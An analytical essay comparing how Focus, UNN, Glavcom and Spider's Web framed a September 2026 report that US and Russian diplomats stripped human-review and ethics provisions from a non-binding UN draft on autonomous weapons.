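# How Ukrainian and Polish outlets reported the US-Russian weakening of the UN draft rules on autonomous weapons, September 2026

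## The Geneva talks and the newspaper report behind the coverage

In the first week of September 2026, American and Russian diplomats at UN-hosted talks in Geneva cut several safeguards from a draft text on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action once activated. The Washington Post reported this on 26 September. Within a day, three Ukrainian outlets (Focus, UNN and Glavcom) and the Polish technology site Spider's Web had published their own versions. All four are secondary reports, meaning they repackage another outlet's reporting and add little or nothing to it.

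Such items are easy to misjudge because a headline's tone doesn't reliably show how closely it follows the original or whether it includes the most important fact. Judging them accurately takes some knowledge of what the diplomats were negotiating, under what rules, and how much the Post's reporters could establish about a closed meeting.

### What the diplomats were negotiating

States have no agreed definition of autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty, describes them in *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) as systems that select and engage targets without human intervention. *US and Russia Led Efforts to Drop 'Human Review Safeguards' from UN* (Yu, 2026), from the South Korean broadcaster SBS, applies the term more loosely to systems in which AI finds and tracks targets in sensor and video data and can perform some or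 all of the attack. A drone that steers itself into a tank after its pilot has selected the tank would fit Yu's description but probably not Human Rights Watch's.

UN documents use the phrase "lethal autonomous weapons systems", but states disagree about the word "lethal". According to the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, most wanted to drop it, while a few, including the US and Russia, insisted on keeping it because it is in the title of the talks. Keeping the word could arguably exempt weapons built to destroy radars or vehicles from the rules.

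The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty under which states restrict or ban weapons they consider excessively injurious or indiscriminate. It has 128 member states. Its rules on particular weapons are in separate protocols, such as those on blinding lasers and incendiary weapons, and a treaty on autonomous weapons negotiated there would most likely become another protocol.

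CCW members have discussed the subject since 2014, in recent years through a Group of Governmental Experts (the expert group). Its members are government delegations rather than scientists, and campaign groups attend as observers. The chair was Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch disarmament ambassador. Le Poidevin (2026) interviewed him for Reuters in March in *Progress on rules for lethal autonomous weapons urgently needed*. The group's mandate gave it three years to develop a "set of elements of an instrument". Its last session ran from 31 August to 4 September 2026, according to a meeting record (UN, 2026).

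"Elements of an instrument" means a list of things an agreement might contain, with no commitment to have an agreement. The text under revision in September (the Geneva draft) was therefore non-binding, and no state would have had a new legal duty even after every state had accepted it. To create such a duty, the CCW's review conference in November would have had to authorise negotiations on a binding instrument, which states would then have had to negotiate and join. Løvold (2026) reported in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that the conference failed to authorise those negotiations. The September deletions repealed no law and lifted no existing restriction on any army, but they weakened the starting point for later negotiations, which is a real loss for those who want a treaty.

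### How the consensus rule works

The CCW decides by consensus, so a text passes without a vote if no state objects. *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), from the Indian news agency IANS, reports that this gives the major military powers considerable influence and lets a single country block provisions that a majority supports.

The history of the talks supports this. Klare (2018) reported in *U.S., Russia Impede Steps to Ban 'Killer Robots'* that the United States and Russia thwarted a move towards binding restrictions in August 2018. Three years later the CCW's sixth review conference ended without a conclusive agreement. A campaigner quoted in the Arms Control Association's *Conference Makes No Progress on Robotic Weapons* said the outcome fell drastically short of what most states wanted. Kahn (2021) explained in Fortune, in *The world just blew a 'historic opportunity'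 to stop killer robots*, that the consensus rule was the obstacle at that conference too. He counted Britain, India and Israel among the opponents, alongside the United States and Russia.

A state that dislikes a text can use the rule to block it outright or to let it through on condition that certain passages are cut. The other delegations must then choose between a weaker text and none at all, and in September 2026 they had to choose with the expert group's mandate about to expire. Saying that the US and Russia "removed" the safeguards is therefore shorthand, because the two states demanded the cuts and the other members let the result pass. Human Rights Watch deplored the cuts but still judged the adopted text a sufficient foundation for negotiations, and some of the governments that reluctantly accepted the cuts may have reasoned the same way.

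### The last day

Much of this was visible while the session was still running. On the afternoon of 4 September, Reuters published *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* (Le Poidevin, 2026), which relied mainly on three diplomats for those doubts. Le Poidevin reported that a majority of countries backed the draft, but that the US and Russia had proposed late changes and deletions. The American position had hardened over the previous six months. The US wanted something closer to guidelines than to a treaty, arguing that international humanitarian law (the law of armed conflict) already governs the conduct of war. It had made formal diplomatic approaches to at least six countries to win support for its position on the text. Delegations were still arguing about the word "lethality" and a section on human judgment and control, and one of the diplomats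 said the window for an agreement was "getting smaller".

The Post report, published 22 days later, covers what happened next. The fullest English relay of it is NV's *U.S. and Russia remove ethical safeguards from draft U.N. agreement* (2026), from a Ukrainian news site that is not one of the four studied here. Over roughly 15 hours, in the Post's words, American and Russian diplomats "hammered away at the document". They did so in a closed session, with the UN's cameras off and civil society observers out of the room. Each of the two delegations had about ten lawyers at work, and the changes came so fast that smaller delegations could not keep up. The Post's reporters listed these deletions:

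- the requirement that weapon systems function in a "predictable" and "reliable" manner;
- a clause obliging users to take ethical considerations into account when they employ AI-based weapons;
- a provision requiring humans to review military targets that AI had identified, before any strike.

The meeting ended in the early hours of 5 September. Later that day the Dutch foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, announced that 128 states had reached consensus.

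Outlets that relayed the Post's account within a day differ on small points. The Post, as NV quotes it, compared the ten lawyers with the whole "diplomatic presence" of other delegations, which was about half as large. Tan (2026), writing for China's state news agency, Xinhua, kept that comparison in *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款*. The IANS version makes a different and less striking claim by comparing lawyers with lawyers. It reports nearly twice as many legal experts as many other countries fielded.

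Another slip concerns a quotation. One of the Post's sources spoke of "death by a thousand cuts". InternetUA's *Росія і США спільно саботують конвенцію щодо військового ШІ* (2026) rendered this in Ukrainian as "paper cuts". Yu told SBS's audience that many minor revisions had gradually killed the consensus, but the consensus survived, and Berendsen was celebrating it within hours. The draft had lost content instead. Neither outlet was careless by journalistic standards. One round of rewriting produces roughly this much distortion, and it would be unfair to hold Focus or Spider's Web to a stricter standard.

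### What the Post's account rests on

The Post relied on three unnamed people familiar with the negotiations and on documents its reporters had seen. The US State Department, the Russian Foreign Ministry and the United Nations did not respond to its requests for comment. The Russian mission in Geneva had given Reuters no comment on 4 September, and the American mission had not immediately responded.

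As a result, the story has two named critics and nobody to put the American or Russian case. Verity Coyle, deputy director for arms in a division of Human Rights Watch, warned that weaker rules could let machines make life-and-death decisions without human control. Nicole van Rooijen, who runs the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots, said the two powers could block whatever the vast majority of states wanted. Both organisations want a treaty. Readers of the relayed versions learn what Washington's opponents think of its motives, but have to go back to Le Poidevin for Washington's own argument.

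Some parts of the account are better supported than others. The scene in the room depends on the three unnamed people, who may well have come from delegations that lost the argument. The "army" of lawyers and the dizzied smaller states sound like the losing side's memory of events. But the Reuters story supports the outline, and its reporter got it from diplomats before anyone knew how the night would end.

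The deletions are better supported, with one exception. Human Rights Watch had published its own list on 7 September, 19 days before the Post. It said the final version dropped references to ethical considerations, predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability (the last two concern whether anyone can work out afterwards why a system chose its target). It also said the text lost all mention of design and development, and that its legal scope narrowed from international law as a whole to international humanitarian law. Human review of targets, the deletion most likely to make a headline, is not on that list. Human Rights Watch also reported that the adopted text affirms that compliance with the law requires human control and judgment. Both accounts can be right if the text lost a specific duty to check targets but kept a general principle. But readers would be wrong to conclude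 from the Post's third item that the text no longer called for any human role.

The documents matter because they make the report a checkable claim about wording rather than just a leaked complaint. Some outlets that repeated the report left them out, which made the evidence look thinner than it was. Tan, NV and IANS mentioned both the people and the documents. Yu mentioned only anonymous sources, as did the Russian government's newspaper, Rossiyskaya Gazeta, in *РФ и США исключили ряд пунктов из проекта контроля за военным ИИ* (2026).

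The Post also included background to the Geneva talks that other outlets could use in their own versions of the story. It reported that American forces had used a chatbot made by the AI company Anthropic to identify nearly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, and that Israel had relied heavily on AI in Gaza. The Pentagon was rewriting its directive on autonomous weapons. President Trump had ordered the update in June with a 90-day deadline, but the new version had not come out by late September.

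The Post's reporters found the requirements for human judgment in the existing directive, from 2023, similar to the language the US had just helped to strike from the UN text. Coyle's explanation was that the US prefers voluntary rules to binding ones when it wants to protect a military and technological lead, and that it has behaved the same way in talks on cyber and space weapons. This fits what Reuters had reported about guidelines. If so, the US was objecting to an international commitment, whatever the Pentagon chose to require of itself. A more dramatic reading is that Washington was about to abandon those requirements at home.

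Very little of the political story was new on 26 September. Reuters had already reported the late deletions, and on the day the text was adopted, van Rooijen had accused the US, Russia and their allies of trying to weaken it (The Express Tribune, *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons*, 2026). Human Rights Watch had published most of the details two days later. The Post added details about the closed room, the lawyers, the 15 hours and the human-review clause. These additions probably explain why the story spread when earlier versions had not, though the newspaper's fame likely helped too.

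### Framing, and the four outlets

Comparing short articles built from the same material calls for some method, and the usual one comes from Robert Entman, an American scholar of political communication. In an article of 1993 he defined framing as selecting some aspects of reality and making them more prominent in a text, so as to promote a particular definition of the problem, an account of its cause, a moral judgement and a remedy. A frame need not contain all four elements, and in a brief news item one or two are often missing. Two reactions to the Geneva text on 5 September, both carried by The Express Tribune, show the grid at work:

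- Berendsen: military technology is evolving rapidly (problem), nobody in particular is at fault (cause), the consensus is "positive news" (judgement), and the text is a step to build on (remedy).
- Van Rooijen: the text is weaker than it should be (problem), the US, Russia and their allies tried to make it so (cause), they deserve blame (judgement), and states need binding rules (remedy).

Neither of them got a fact wrong. They were talking about the same document on the same day.

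A single verb can also change the frame. On 27 September, Rossiyskaya Gazeta wrote in its headline that Russia and the US were "excluding a number of points" from a draft on the control of military AI. The same day, InternetUA ran a text from the Ukrainian agency UNIAN under a headline that described the two as jointly "sabotaging" a convention. The Ukrainian headline conveys a problem, a cause and a judgement, while the Russian one gives a cause, barely suggests a problem and makes no judgement. The articles differ less than the headlines, since Rossiyskaya Gazeta opens its text by calling the deleted provisions fundamental restrictions.

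Anyone can check all of that on the page, but not why an editor chose the verb "sabotage". The editor may have believed the word was accurate, been in a hurry, or copied an agency headline. The same caution applies to placement (the section, tags, picture and linked stories an outlet gives an item), although we can at least infer from it which readers the item was likely to reach.

The four outlets are all privately owned and serve different publics. Focus began as a weekly news magazine and now runs a general news site with Russian and Ukrainian editions. *Смертельное оружие* ("Deadly weapon") (Kaduk, 2026) appeared in its military section at 21:33 Kyiv time, the same day the Post published its report. UNN, short for Ukrainian National News, is a news agency whose brief items serve general readers and other newsrooms. Glavcom, founded by Viktor Shlinchak, is a Kyiv news site that leans towards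 domestic politics and attracts readers who follow it. Spider's Web started as Przemysław Pająk's technology blog and grew into one of Poland's best-known technology sites. Its readers come for phones, software and science, so a UN disarmament meeting is an unusual subject for it.

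## What Focus, UNN and Glavcom wrote

Focus published its version at 21:33 Kyiv time on Saturday 26 September, UNN at 02:55 the next morning and Glavcom at 07:15. Glavcom's page metadata show a last edit at 03:03, so the writer had probably finished within minutes of UNN's item appearing, and Glavcom held the piece until morning. The three newsrooms thus turned one English article into Ukrainian in about five and a half hours on a weekend night, so not much should be read into any single word.

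### Focus

Focus published Kaduk's article in its military section in Ukrainian and Russian, four seconds apart. The Ukrainian headline is "Смертоносна зброя: США та РФ виступили проти контролю людей над рішеннями ШІ щодо ударів" ("Deadly weapon: the US and Russia opposed human control over AI's decisions on strikes"). It is followed by a dash and the word "ЗМІ" ("media"), which Ukrainian sites usually add to show that they are repeating someone else's claim.

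The summary line is narrower than the headline. It says that representatives of the two countries "secured the removal" of two provisions from a UN draft: a human check on targets selected by AI, and respect for ethical norms before anyone uses an autonomous weapon. The picture is a stock image from Pixabay, a free photo library, and its caption is broader than the headline. According to the caption, the US and Russia opposed people operating weapon systems with AI. The first screen therefore describes the dispute in three ways, as being about controlling strikes in the headline, checking targets in the summary and operating the weapons in the caption. Only the claim about checking targets matches Kaduk's account of the deletions later in the article.

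Focus also gave search engines a different headline. It begins "ШІ хочуть дозволити обирати цілі для смертоносної зброї", roughly "They want to let AI choose targets for deadly weapons", and adds that the US and Russia have loosened restrictions. The Ukrainian doesn't name "they", but the headline attributes this intention to the two governments, and the article gives no evidence of it.

The verbs also differ between the two versions. In the Ukrainian text, the two states "пом'якшили" (softened) a number of safeguards, while in the Russian text they "ослабили" (weakened) them. The Russian text has a couple of typing errors that the Ukrainian lacks, so Kaduk may have written it first, and the gentler verb may have come from the translation.

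Kaduk keeps the three deletions, the non-binding status of the talks and the meeting planned for November. He drops nearly all of the Post report's vivid details, including the closed room, the cameras being off, the 15 hours and the teams of lawyers. He also leaves out the AI-assisted targeting in Iran and Gaza and the Pentagon's rewriting of its own directive. Most of these cuts are normal in a short item, but he also omits the documents that the Post's reporters had seen, which affects how far readers should trust the story. He attributes it only to "insiders" and anonymous sources, without saying how many there were.

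Kaduk quotes only Verity Coyle of Human Rights Watch, and his version of her warning is a little stronger than the English one. In the English that NV reproduced, she warned that machines "can make life‑and‑death decisions without human control". In Focus, the machines "will make" such decisions "without human participation". Focus keeps her opening "it could mean", so the sentence is still a warning and not a prediction. Participation requires much less than control. A soldier who presses a button to confirm whatever the software proposes is participating, though a critic of autonomous weapons would say that he controls very little.

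The body of the article does not mention Ukraine, the front or drones, and Russia appears only as a party to a negotiation. The war first comes up after the news report, in a line beginning "Нагадуємо" ("We remind you"), which refers readers to an opinion piece on how widely Russia already uses AI and how this helps it wage war.

That piece is *ШІ йде на війну* ("AI goes to war") by Dmytro Chumachenko (2026), whom Focus describes as a scientist. It had appeared in the opinion section on 15 September, and its keywords include AI drones, sabotage and cyberwar. In its introduction to the piece, Focus contrasted a world community sunk in "moral torments" about AI with a Russia that stubbornly puts the technology to use.

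This is an odd text to recommend alongside the Geneva story. Kaduk's article presents the duty to consider ethics as a protection that two powerful states have removed, while the recommended text is written with some impatience at other people's scruples. A person could hold both views, wanting rules for everybody and still resenting being the only one who hesitates, but Focus does not try to reconcile them. Ukrainian news sites routinely carry "We remind you" lines, and whoever added this one may simply have looked for the latest item about Russia and AI. A second reminder, about the heads of three leading AI companies, has no evident link to the war.

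### UNN

UNN (2026) headlined its item *США та росія послабили правила для бойового ШІ* ("The US and russia have weakened the rules for combat AI"). After a colon, the headline adds that machines "may get more freedom to decide whom to attack". In a two-sentence summary, UNN reports that the UN draft no longer requires a human to check a target before a strike, and that this may increase the risk of mistaken attacks and civilian casualties. The author field in the page's metadata contains UNN's Facebook address instead of a journalist's name.

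UNN devoted its headline and summary, which other newsrooms and readers scrolling a feed see first, to the human check. Neither includes predictability, reliability or ethics, the other things the Post reported as deleted. The choice makes sense for a general audience, because the idea of a person looking at a target before a weapon hits it is easy to understand, whereas "predictable" and "reliable" need explaining. It also puts all the emphasis on the one deletion that Human Rights Watch had not listed.

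UNN's summary refers to "mistaken attacks", but Coyle's warning, which NV gives in full, does not mention mistakes. She warns of civilian harm, weaker accountability and a slide into automated warfare. UNN seems to have reasoned that a check exists to catch errors, so removing it lets more of them through. This is sensible, but it shifts the concern slightly towards machines that make mistakes, whereas Coyle objects to a machine deciding to kill even when it has identified the right target.

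UNN hedges in a different place from Focus. Its headline and summary both use "may" before the consequences, so the agency does not claim that machines have already gained any freedom. But neither mentions the Washington Post or "media", and both state as fact what the US and Russia did.

The verb "послабити" can mean to weaken, to loosen or to relax, and UNN's English edition used "relaxed". In English, weakening rules suggests damage, while relaxing them could be an ordinary administrative decision. The Ukrainian word covers both senses, although the second half of the headline leaves little doubt about which is meant.

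The metadata label the Geneva story "Слайдер" ("slider"), a common name for the rotating panel of top stories on a home page. UNN's item of 26 August, *ООН і МКЧХ закликали встановити обмеження на автономну зброю* ("The UN and the ICRC have called for limits on autonomous weapons"), has "Світ" ("World") in the same field. UNN therefore probably gave the Geneva story more prominence than the August appeal by the heads of the UN and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). Unlike the September summary, the August one included a remedy, negotiations on legally binding limits. Shortly after 05:15, the counter beside the September headline showed 12,403 views, about as many as the items UNN had published in the preceding hours.

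Neither the headline nor the summary mentions Ukraine, the front or drones, though almost everything in the latest-news column around them does. Just above the Geneva item, UNN reported that a Ukrainian evacuation robot called MAUL had brought out a wounded soldier despite hitting a mine and being struck by a drone. Just below it was a story about a dispute over whether Ukraine may manufacture Patriot missiles. A list of longer articles on the same page included one on SPECTR, an AI platform that Ukrainian combat units are testing. The news column is chronological, so no editor chose to place these stories together, but a reader in Kyiv would still have seen "machines may get more freedom" a few lines from news of a robot working for the Ukrainian side.

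### Why UNN writes "росія"

Ukrainian spelling requires a capital letter for country names. After the full-scale invasion of February 2022, many Ukrainians, including some newsrooms, stopped capitalizing Russia, and often Moscow, the Kremlin and Putin, to show disrespect. English has no settled equivalent, though lowercase "russia" conveys the idea.

UNN routinely writes Russian names in lower case, whatever the subject. On the same night, its headlines had "росія" (Russia) and "лавров" (Sergei Lavrov, the Russian foreign minister) in lower case even at the start of a sentence. In August it did the same with the city of Moscow and the Tambov region. On 16 November it ran the headline *США і рф можуть заблокувати переговори про обмеження автономної зброї* ("The US and the rf may block talks on limiting autonomous weapons"). Another headline in that day's feed listed the participants of a coming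 summit as Trump, putin and Xi.

The agency does not apply the rule everywhere. Its index of people in the news capitalizes Lavrov's name and includes his patronymic. UNN's Russian version of the Geneva item capitalizes "Россия", as do most headlines around it, but two nearby lines keep "лавровым" and "кремля" in lower case. Most likely, UNN's editors or software restore the capitals when they produce the Russian edition and miss a few. If UNN had restored them deliberately to spare Russian-speaking readers, it would probably have been more thorough.

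UNN's lowercase "росія" reflects its contempt for Russia, not how it divided the blame for Geneva. Somebody coding these headlines for hostility could easily take the spelling as a sign that UNN blamed Moscow more than Washington. Focus, Glavcom and InternetUA all capitalise the name, although InternetUA's headline is harsher than UNN's. The small letter does single out Russia in a sentence that describes both states doing the same thing, though regular readers have probably stopped noticing it.

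### Glavcom

Litvinova (2026) wrote the longest of the three articles, *ШІ отримує більше свободи* ("AI gets more freedom"), for Glavcom's "HiTech" section. The headline continues "США та Росія змінили правила застосування зброї" ("the US and Russia have changed the rules for using weapons"). A line below it cites Human Rights Watch's view that weak rules on AI weapons mean more civilian victims and less accountability. The caption to the illustrative photograph says the treaty talks lasted more than 15 hours, but Litvinova's text correctly gives that figure for the final day.

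She keeps far more of the Post report than Kaduk does. Her article includes the last-day session, the absence of cameras and observers, the three sources and the about ten lawyers on each side. It also covers the American use of a chatbot in Iran, Israel's use of AI in Gaza and the overdue Pentagon directive. But she too leaves out the documents, so both Focus and Glavcom rely only on anonymous testimony.

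In two places her wording matches other outlets' versions. She writes that American and Russian lawyers outnumbered other countries' lawyers by two to one, and IANS reported much the same. In her text, one of the Post's sources speaks of death by a thousand "paper cuts", as in InternetUA's version. Two writers are unlikely to have added the word "paper" independently. Either they drew on a shared translation or the word was in the Post's article, in which case the Ukrainian rendering was not a mistake.

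The article's version of Coyle's warning about life-and-death decisions is close to the English and keeps the word "control". Litvinova describes an American delegation well prepared to defend its military autonomy. Nicole van Rooijen of Stop Killer Robots says that the US and Russia do not support binding rules and have disproportionate influence on the talks. Richard Lennane, a disarmament adviser in the ICRC's legal service, argues that global treaties can affect the use of weapons, as they have with chemical and biological arms and anti-personnel mines.

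Glavcom includes a sentence from Lennane, who does not appear in Focus or NV. He says agreements to restrict weapons have worked before. Without that claim, readers may well wonder why it matters if diplomats in Geneva delete a clause from a non-binding document. The claim is debatable, because armies have used both chemical weapons and mines since the treaties banning them came into force. But it gives Glavcom's readers a reason to care about the rules as well as the danger of the weapons.

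The article also comes closest to giving an American point of view. Litvinova recalls Donald Trump's speech to the UN General Assembly, in which he rejected a "globalist" scheme to control AI and stressed that he intended to keep America's technological lead. He was talking about AI in general, not the Geneva draft. Still, readers can infer from the speech why Washington might dislike the draft, which they can't do from Kaduk's article.

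Two of the eleven paragraphs mention the war in Ukraine, both under the sub-heading "Штучний інтелект уже воює" ("AI is already fighting"). After the passage on Iran and Gaza, Litvinova writes that similar trends are increasingly visible at the front in Ukraine, where both sides rely more and more on autonomous systems to hit targets. She very likely added this sentence herself, since it links to an earlier Glavcom article and NV and InternetUA have nothing equivalent in their retellings of the Post's story. The earlier article is about what Glavcom, following the New York Times, called Ukraine's most powerful weapon, a system that holds Russia back.

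The most informative words in the passage are "both sides." Focus ends with a link about Russia's use of AI, while Litvinova tells readers that their own army uses it too. Her article's sub-headline warns about civilian deaths, but she doesn't remark on the tension between that warning and Ukraine's use of AI, or ask what Ukraine wanted from the Geneva talks.

Near the end of her article, Litvinova recalls President Zelensky's remark that the war must end before artificial intelligence, and not only people, begins to make decisions on the battlefield. The article also reports that autonomous systems are already hitting targets on both sides of the line. The two statements are compatible if such systems carry out decisions that people have made, but Litvinova does not explain this.

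The news text ends with the Pentagon's unpublished directive. The first item in the "read also" list below it is a report that a Russian drone with AI had killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia, a south-eastern city close to the front. The article doesn't mention a drone anywhere else. The site's navigation bar counts the days of the war, which had reached 1,677 on 27 September.

### The frames compared

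The table applies Entman's four elements to the three items and lists their references to the war in Ukraine. The UNN column covers the item's headline and summary.

| | Focus | UNN | Glavcom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem | Machines could decide on human lives without people taking part | Nobody has to check the target, so mistaken attacks and civilian casualties may increase | AI gets more freedom; more civilian victims, less accountability |
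| Cause | US and Russian delegations | The US and Russia | US and Russian delegations, with many lawyers, in a closed session |
| Judgement | Coyle's | Only what "weakened" implies | Coyle's and van Rooijen's |
| Remedy | A binding treaty with clear rules, on the agenda in November | None | A binding treaty, with earlier weapons bans as precedent |
| War in Ukraine | Not in the body; one closing link | None | Two paragraphs, plus links |

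All three outlets blame the US and Russia together, and none suggests that either led the other. They also leave out the other 126 members, who let the result pass. Much of this agreement comes from their shared source, so the three reports are not independent verdicts.

The three headlines use different verbs. Focus wrote that the United States and Russia "opposed" human control, and readers learn only from the summary line whether they succeeded. UNN used "weaken", so its readers can tell from the headline that the rules were changed and in which direction. Glavcom used "changed", which gives no direction, and the second half of its headline could, on its own, describe a tightening of the rules.

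Glavcom uses the mildest verb for the two governments but makes the boldest claim about machines. In the first half of its headline, AI is the subject and "gets" more freedom, in the present tense and without a "may". UNN makes nearly the same claim about freedom but keeps it conditional. Its headline also adds "whom to attack". Because "кого" ("whom") is used for people, not objects, the reader pictures a human target rather than a tank.

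UNN and Glavcom both call the non-binding draft "rules" in their headlines, while Focus does not use the word in its headline. Litvinova calls the text a draft treaty in her first sentence and does not mention that the talks are advisory until her ninth paragraph. Kaduk mentions this in the sixth of his seven paragraphs. Someone who stops after the opening of either article could easily believe that a legal restraint on weapons had just disappeared.

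### How other Ukrainian outlets worded the story

InternetUA's headline stands out even among these because it uses the verb "sabotage" and names Russia before the United States, whereas Focus, UNN and Glavcom all name the US first. It is also in the present tense, as though the sabotage were still going on, three weeks after the session had closed. The UNIAN text under the headline is much calmer. Its opening sentence names the US first, and it never uses the verb "sabotage", saying instead that the two countries "seek the removal" of provisions and "resist" the idea of strict human control.

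InternetUA's article has the harshest headline and some of the best sourcing. It mentions both the three informants and the documents, and it explains what the Pentagon's 2023 directive required. The text does not mention Ukraine, the front or drones.

NV's English headline, "U.S. and Russia remove ethical safeguards", refers to the deletion that UNN's headline and summary omit. "Ethical" may be meant to cover all three cuts, but taken literally it describes only one, the most abstract. NV illustrated the story with a photograph of the co-founders of Hugging Face and Anthropic, two AI companies, addressing the UN Security Council on 23 September, rather than one of diplomats or soldiers. The article has no Ukrainian angle. NV mentions the war only in the donation appeal beneath it, where it tells foreign readers that "the military war may be swinging in our favor".

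ZN.UA, a former Kyiv weekly that is now a website, covered the same UN text twice, very differently. On 5 September its war section relayed a Reuters story under the headline *У Женеві 128 держав погодили міжнародні правила для автономної зброї* ("In Geneva, 128 states have agreed international rules for autonomous weapons"). The first sentence is about an autonomous drone that had selected its own precise target during an attack on Zaporizhzhia. The article then turns to Geneva and calls the outcome the biggest advance in more than ten years of discussion. Van Rooijen's complaint that states had badly diluted the text in the last hours comes further down.

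At 04:21 on 27 September ZN.UA returned to the subject in its technology section, citing the Post as its source and crediting the illustration to ChatGPT. The headline now said that the US and Russia had "weakened" the rules for controlling autonomous weapons. The article no longer opened with the drone over Zaporizhzhia but with the negotiators and their deletions. It also seems to have been written in haste. One sentence names the US State Department, the Russian Foreign Ministry and the UN but has no verb, so it leaves out that none of the three had answered the Post's questions.

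## Spider's Web and the headline "two countries against the rest of the world"

Spider's Web was the last of the four to publish, at 16:00 Polish time on Sunday 27 September, more than 19 hours after Focus. *Sztuczna inteligencja ma decydować o śmierci. Dwa kraje kontra reszta świata* (2026), by Maciej Gajewski, is the most openly argued of the four articles. Gajewski had to persuade the readers of a technology site that a disarmament meeting concerned them.

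The headline translates as "Artificial intelligence is to decide about death. Two countries against the rest of the world". Spider's Web names the countries in the summary line, where it writes that the United States and Russia have "jointly weakened" the regulation of "killer AI" and that this "may be one of the most important technology stories of the year".

### Gajewski's argument

Gajewski begins with the general discussion of AI rather than with Geneva. He writes that people mostly talk about chatbots, image generators and the race between OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Some worry about their jobs, while others enjoy models that can write code or replace helpline staff. Meanwhile, he says, a potentially much more important debate is going on about using AI to wage war.

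He first mentions the UN talks in the second paragraph, where his wording is more exact than the summary's. He writes that American and Russian representatives significantly weakened a "draft document", whereas in the summary they weakened "regulations". The issue, he writes, is whether a human being will still take the final decision to use lethal force or whether "we" will hand that decision to algorithms. That is a much larger question than whether a non-binding text should ask people to review targets. The "we" also fits poorly with the headline, which sets two countries against everyone else, because it implies that everyone would give up the decision together.

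Under the sub-heading "This is no longer a discussion about the future", Gajewski argues that readers can no longer dismiss autonomous weapons as a distant problem. He cites the American army's use of an Anthropic chatbot in Iran, Israel's use of AI, and the war in Ukraine. He concedes that five or ten years ago people could leave such weapons to the next generation, as something out of a futuristic video game.

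Gajewski takes the Iranian and Israeli examples from the Post report but softens them a little. He calls the nearly 1,000 targets "potential" and introduces them with "miała wykorzystać", a construction Polish journalists use for things they have heard but not established. He leaves out the war in Gaza and the people killed in it, and writes only that Israel has for years been developing AI to analyse intelligence and plan operations.

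The headline uses the same auxiliary verb in the present tense. "Ma decydować" can mean that AI is reportedly going to decide about death, or that somebody intends it to. Most readers will probably choose the second meaning, because the next sentence mentions two countries that might intend this.

Gajewski most likely added the Ukrainian example himself. He writes that the war has shown the world a new generation of conflicts in which drones, reconnaissance systems and algorithms that analyse battlefield images matter as much as tanks, artillery or fighter jets. Litvinova also brought in Ukraine straight after Iran and Gaza in her Glavcom article, but she wrote about the two armies using the weapons. Gajewski doesn't mention in this paragraph that Russia, which he has just blamed for weakening the UN text, is fighting that war.

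He comes to the deletions only after this, under the sub-heading "Co właściwie wykreślono?" ("What exactly was struck out?"). InternetUA reports the deletions first and the armies' use of AI later, as background. Gajewski's order suits people who don't follow arms control, because they know why a clause might matter before they learn that it was deleted. The first deletion he lists is the requirement that military AI be "predictable" and "reliable".

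Up to this point, the article mentions no delegations besides the American and Russian ones. Gajewski does not name a country that argued against the cuts, say how many states backed the draft, or explain the consensus rule. Israel, Iran and Ukraine appear only as examples of AI at war. His text therefore supports the "two countries" part of the headline but does not show that "the rest of the world" opposed them.

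### The tags and the linked stories

The article is tagged Anthropic, OpenAI, artificial intelligence and USA, but not Russia, the UN, Ukraine, drones or the military. The tags suggest a piece about AI companies, but Gajewski mentions these companies mainly to direct his readers' attention elsewhere. OpenAI appears once before the list of deletions, as a competitor in a commercial race, alongside Google, which has no tag. Only Anthropic has any part in the military story, through its chatbot.

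Spider's Web probably didn't omit the "Russia" tag to direct attention to Washington, since its tags on other articles also leave out main subjects. *Maszyna sama wybrała cel i zabiła. Ten dzień zapisze się w historii* (2026), from 24 August, is about Russian drones that, according to its summary, have begun killing without operators, yet it is tagged with military drones, AI and the chip-maker Nvidia, but not Russia. *Bot pierwszy raz zestrzelił odrzutowego drona. Ukraina postawiła robotyczne wieżyczki* (2026), from 10 October, has tags for Ukraine and military drones but not for AI, although its summary describes a Ukrainian weapon made of "a machine gun, a camera and AI". In November the site tagged *Maszyna sama zdecyduje, kogo zabić. Mocarstwa nie chcą zakazu przerażającej broni* (2026) with Russia and the UN but not the USA, though the summary covers both powers.

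The site evidently tags loosely, since it had suitable labels for Ukraine and military drones but didn't apply them to the Geneva story. The company names may attract more readers than "UN" does. Anthropic is listed first only because the tags are in alphabetical order.

The article's placement is more military than its tags. It is in the "Militaria" section, and links to three other stories appear after the second paragraph. Their headlines are about an army's plan to fly blood by drone to the wounded at the front, a French aircraft over the Suwałki gap, and a car manufacturer that makes missiles for the Patriot air-defence system. The Suwałki gap is the land between Belarus and the Russian exclave of Kaliningrad that connects Poland to Lithuania, and NATO planners worry that Russia could attack there. The article's headline puts the United States and Russia on the same side, while the links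 just below it reflect the usual picture of European security, in which Russia is the threat and American weapons are part of the defence.

### What "two against all" does in a headline

The second sentence of the Spider's Web headline, "two countries against the rest of the world", has no verb, so it describes a contest without specifying what either side did. Its word for "against" is "kontra", which Polish writers use for boxing matches and lawsuits. Focus, UNN and Glavcom each used a verb for what the two states did, which committed them to claims that readers could check. The Spider's Web phrase also leaves out the countries' names, which gives people a reason to read on.

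The site's house style may explain much of this. The headlines of the August, October and November articles and the three linked stories all consist of two short sentences. The first usually presents a machine or a striking fact, and the second adds a twist or raises the stakes ("This day will go down in history", "The pace is record-breaking"). An editor following that pattern needed something short and dramatic after "Artificial intelligence is to decide about death", and may not have had any particular view of the diplomacy.

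The wording presents two rivals as one actor. The summary reinforces this with "wspólnie" ("jointly"), which can mean that the two states coordinated or merely that both took part. Tan describes each delegation as having its own lawyers and mentions no arrangement between them. Tan also cites a 27 September analysis by the East Asia Institute, a South Korean think tank, which traced the outcome to both the Trump administration's scepticism about international oversight of AI and Russia's distrust of Western-led rules. The institute added that the two states share an interest as nuclear powers with permanent seats on the UN Security Council. On this account, they had different reasons for wanting the same deletions, which is a likelier explanation than an agreed plan.

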